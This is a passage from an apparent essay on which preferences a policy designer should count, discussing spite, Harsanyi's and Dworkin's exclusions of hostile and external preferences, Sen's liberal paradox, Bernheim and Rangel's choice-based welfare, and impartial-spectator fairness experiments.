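The guidelines of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) come close to this view. They tell analysts to respect people's preferences and not substitute their own. Carson and Hanemann, in a handbook chapter on surveys of this kind, likewise make no assumption about why a person values something. They describe "existence value", an idea the economist John Krutilla introduced in 1967. He noticed that people may pay to preserve a wilderness they never intend to visit. A person who wants cranes to survive for the cranes' own sake is like Ben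 when he cares only about Ann's safety, because cranes pay no taxes that the person could regret on their behalf.

Such payments may not measure a benefit to the person who makes them. Bergstrom describes a follow-up survey of people who had said they would pay to restore animal populations. About 40% said they wanted to do their fair share. Someone may pay out of duty and be no better off for it. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann use Amartya Sen's phrase "definitional egoism" for the habit of treating every reason for a choice as a benefit to the chooser.

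Spite is a harder problem. Suppose the junction costs only 80, and Ben now resents Ann, so that each unit she gains makes him half a unit worse off. The project can still benefit both of them. Without the resentment, Ann would have to pay at least 50, because Ben won't pay more than 30. With it, Ben objects to any arrangement that leaves her much better off, so she must pay at least 53.33 and he pays at most 26.67.

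When the designer adds up everyone's satisfaction and nobody receives compensation, spite can outweigh the harm to its victim. If a hundred people each get one unit of enjoyment from seeing somebody humiliated, and the victim loses 90, the humiliation raises the total by 10.

### Leaving out spite

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences but refused to count sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argues that the reason for counting other people's wants is goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. A hostile person's other wants still count.

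Harsanyi's rule handles the case of the hundred spectators, but a designer who applies it also has to tell envy from a sense of justice, and the two can produce the same behaviour. In Bierbrauer and colleagues' trade experiment, some buyers gave up two cents to take more than a euro from a seller who was doing better than they were. They may have been envious, or they may have objected to an unfair division. Harsanyi's rule would discard the first motive and keep the second, but we can't tell from the buyers' choices which one they had.

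The rule also keeps all friendly wants, which can be unfair to people without friends. Suppose a council can rebuild only one of two junctions. One would protect Ann and the other Petra, and each woman values her own safety at 60. Ben values Ann's safety at 30, and nobody in particular cares about Petra's. If Ben's concern counts, Ann's junction wins by 90 to 60, and Petra stays at risk because she is less popular.

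### Leaving out all wants about what others have

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objects to this. He separates personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wants, swimmers benefit from other people's support as well as from their own preferences. Dworkin regards this as double counting, and as a breach of the principle that everyone counts equally. Counting contempt is also a breach, because it makes a person's share depend on how little others think of them.

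Dworkin and Bergstrom mean different things by double counting. Bergstrom objects to adding a benefit while ignoring its cost. That error doesn't arise when Ben cares only about Ann's safety, and the economist's calculation includes his 30. Dworkin would still leave it out, because Petra deserves the same protection as Ann regardless of who their friends are.

Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that the town counts nobody twice. It counts the swimmer's want once and the admirer's once, and ignoring the admirer would fail to treat him as an equal. Hart's arithmetic seems right. Dworkin later put more weight on a narrower argument about people, such as Nazis, who want some others to count for less. A procedure meant to weigh everyone equally can't consistently give weight to a want that people be weighed unequally. That is a strong reason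 to exclude the Nazi's want but not Ben's, since he has no view about how much Petra should count.

Excluding external preferences also removes many that most people would want to keep. A father's wish for his daughter to be safe is an external preference, and so is a wealthy person's wish for the poor to have more. The daughter's own wants and those of the poor still count, but people who can't express their wants, such as small children, may depend on others to do it for them. Harsanyi nevertheless later decided to exclude all external preferences, for much the same reason as Dworkin.

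Dworkin didn't expect governments to carry out the exclusion directly. A ballot doesn't record whether a voter wants something for himself or against somebody else, and the voter may not know. He concluded that people need rights that a majority can't override, at least where external preferences are likely to decide the result. A designer who trains a program on votes faces the same problem, and the protections for minorities that Koster and colleagues suggested against a tyranny of the majority would serve a similar purpose to those rights.

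### Filtering wants before counting them

Rights of this kind rule out certain outcomes, however many people want them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), argues for also filtering the wants themselves, so that some are never counted. The two methods can give different results. If a right protects Petra from humiliation but the spectators' malice still counts, that malice can influence every decision the right doesn't cover.

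Goodin needs a reason for filtering wants beyond the designer's disapproval. One reason is that people have wants about their own wants. A smoker may wish not to crave cigarettes, and a man may be ashamed of his jealousy. If the designer ignores the craving or the jealousy, these people may feel better understood. Another reason is that we count people's preferences because we respect people, and this respect can hardly require us to count a wish to degrade somebody.

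Goodin also thinks that people filter their own wants when they take part in public decisions. A person who has to defend a proposal in front of the neighbours will find it awkward to say he supports it out of spite. If this is right, the designer may be able to rely on public discussion to filter wants instead of censoring any.

This probably depends heavily on the setting. Players in the Democratic AI experiments voted privately, without discussion, and mostly chose whichever rule paid them more. Discussion may also teach people to hide a motive without giving it up. For example, a neighbour who objects to something out of spite can usually cite traffic as the reason.

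Officials who filter preferences may discard whatever they dislike. Harsanyi's list of hostile motives is at least short, but a general power to remove unworthy preferences could be used to exclude the wants of any unpopular group, which is the outcome Dworkin was trying to prevent.

### Sen's paradox

Even a rule of acting on wants about other people only when everybody agrees can conflict with personal liberty, as Amartya Sen shows in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Economists call this rule the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

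There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers, whom Sen's commentators call Prude and Lewd. One of them can read it, or neither can.

- Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it would do him good. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let it go to waste.

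Now suppose that each person may decide whether he himself reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does.

1. Prude doesn't want to read it, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
2. Lewd does want to read it, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

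These three judgments form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, one of them ranks another outcome above it. Sen proves that no rule can avoid such conflicts for every possible set of preferences if it follows the Pareto principle and lets at least two people each decide one personal matter.

The problem comes from each man's wants about what the other reads. If the designer follows Dworkin and ignores these meddlesome wants, the third judgment disappears. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, as we might expect in a free society, but both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. Anyone who protects liberty this way has to accept that the result may be worse in the view of everyone concerned.

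The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that people can give up their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be happier. This is a reasonable answer when people can make such deals and keep them. Sen doubted that they could, because somebody would have to check what Lewd reads at home and whether Prude is really reading the book, and enforcing the agreement could itself threaten liberty.

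Robert Nozick's solution was to take rights out of the ranking. Each person first makes his own choices, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Sen proposed in 1976 that a person might have a meddlesome want but not wish it to count. Lewd could want Prude to read the book and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business. Sen proved that it is enough for one person to respect everyone's rights in this way, though a society of people like Prude and Lewd may not contain such a person. His proposal is close to Goodin's idea that people filter their own wants, and has the advantage that no official has to do it for them.

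### Wants and mistakes

A designer may also doubt whether a choice reflects any want at all. Harsanyi proposed counting only "true" preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. Nobody can observe such preferences directly. The EPA guidelines avoid the problem by assuming that people are rational and consistent, on the grounds that economists are still working out how to measure welfare when people are not.

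In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to determine which wants should count using only people's choices. They assume that a choice depends on both the options and the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the wording of a question or the order of a list. They count one option as clearly better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If the choice between them changes with the conditions, the designer treats the comparison as undecided.

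Suppose Ann would pay 60 for the junction when an interviewer tells her that it halves her risk of a fatal accident, but only 20 when told that it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. Both statements are true. Ben's private value is 30, so the project is worth between 50 and 90. It passes if it costs 40 and fails if it costs 100, but if it costs 70, we can't tell from Ann's choices whether it should pass.

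To narrow the range, Bernheim and Rangel allow the designer to disregard a choice if there is independent evidence that something went wrong with the person's attention, memory, forecasting or learning. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they know that cars drive on the left but look the wrong way out of habit. In Ann's case, the interviewer could ask her afterwards how large the original risk was. If she had no idea how small it was and had taken "half" to mean a large reduction, the designer would have a reason to discard the 60.

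The designer can't discard a choice just because it looks foolish. Applicants who ranked an unfunded place above a funded one because they misunderstood the matching rules made a mistake in this sense, but those who did so to avoid disappointment may not have. A spiteful choice can easily pass the test, since someone can be attentive and well informed and still choose to harm a rival. The test therefore can't replace Harsanyi's or Dworkin's exclusions, which apply to things people really do want.

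It also relies on the designer's judgment. Many comparisons stay undecided if the designer discards no choices, but discarding a lot of them makes the result depend on which conditions he or she trusts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural economists for assuming that a consistent set of wants underlies people's errors. Bernheim and Rangel rely on this assumption less than most, because they allow that some comparisons have no answer. Even so, when Ann understands both descriptions of the risk and still gives two different figures, there may be no correct value for the designer to find.

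### Dividing other people's money

Some experimenters have asked "impartial spectators", who gain nothing themselves, to decide how income should be distributed between strangers. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, recruited about a thousand spectators in the United States and a thousand in Norway. Each spectator could redistribute real money between two workers who had done an online job, one of whom started with $6 and the other with nothing.

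Each spectator faced one of three situations. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker got the $6. In the second, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had decided again, but giving the poorer worker $1 took $2 from the other, so an equal division left each with $2 and wasted $2.

The division affects the total only in the third situation, where a spectator who wanted the largest total would have left the $6 where it was. Adding this cost changed people's choices fairly little in either country. Whether the $6 came from luck or work mattered much more. Many spectators who would have divided lottery winnings equally let the more productive worker keep a larger share, even though an equal split would not have reduced the total.

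Since each spectator saw only one situation, Almås and colleagues estimated how common each view was by comparing groups. They counted spectators as egalitarians if they divided the money equally even when one worker had earned it, and as libertarians if they left everything with the lottery winner. To estimate the share of meritocrats, they subtracted the share who favoured the lucky worker from the share who favoured the more productive one.

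| View | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | about 15% | about 35% |
| Meritocratic | just under 40% | just over 40% |
| Libertarian | just under 30% | about 14% |

The remaining spectators didn't fit any of the three descriptions. In both countries, the largest group wanted neither equality for its own sake nor the highest total.

Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries in *Fairness Across the World*. The source of the inequality again mattered much more than the cost of reducing it. But people in different countries disagreed about whether inequality due to luck is fair. The meritocratic view was the most common in Western countries, while egalitarian and libertarian views had a good deal of support elsewhere. A designer who generalized from the American or Norwegian results would therefore be wrong about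 what people in much of the world consider fair.

The usual social welfare functions, such as total income or equality times productivity, depend only on final payoffs, so they give a split of $6 and $0 the same score whether the $6 came from a lottery or from better work. Most meritocrats would score the two cases differently, so to represent their view the designer has to record how people got their money. That is easy with two online workers but very hard in an economy where talent, effort and luck all contribute to the same salary. The spectators were also dividing only a few dollars between strangers, and might have chosen differently about their own country's taxes.

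These choices are all external preferences, since they concern what somebody else should have. Dworkin's rule would keep them out of the total, but a designer can still use them as advice on which objective to choose. If most Norwegians favour a certain division and the government adopts it for that reason, also adding their satisfaction at seeing it to the scheme's benefits would count the same opinion twice.
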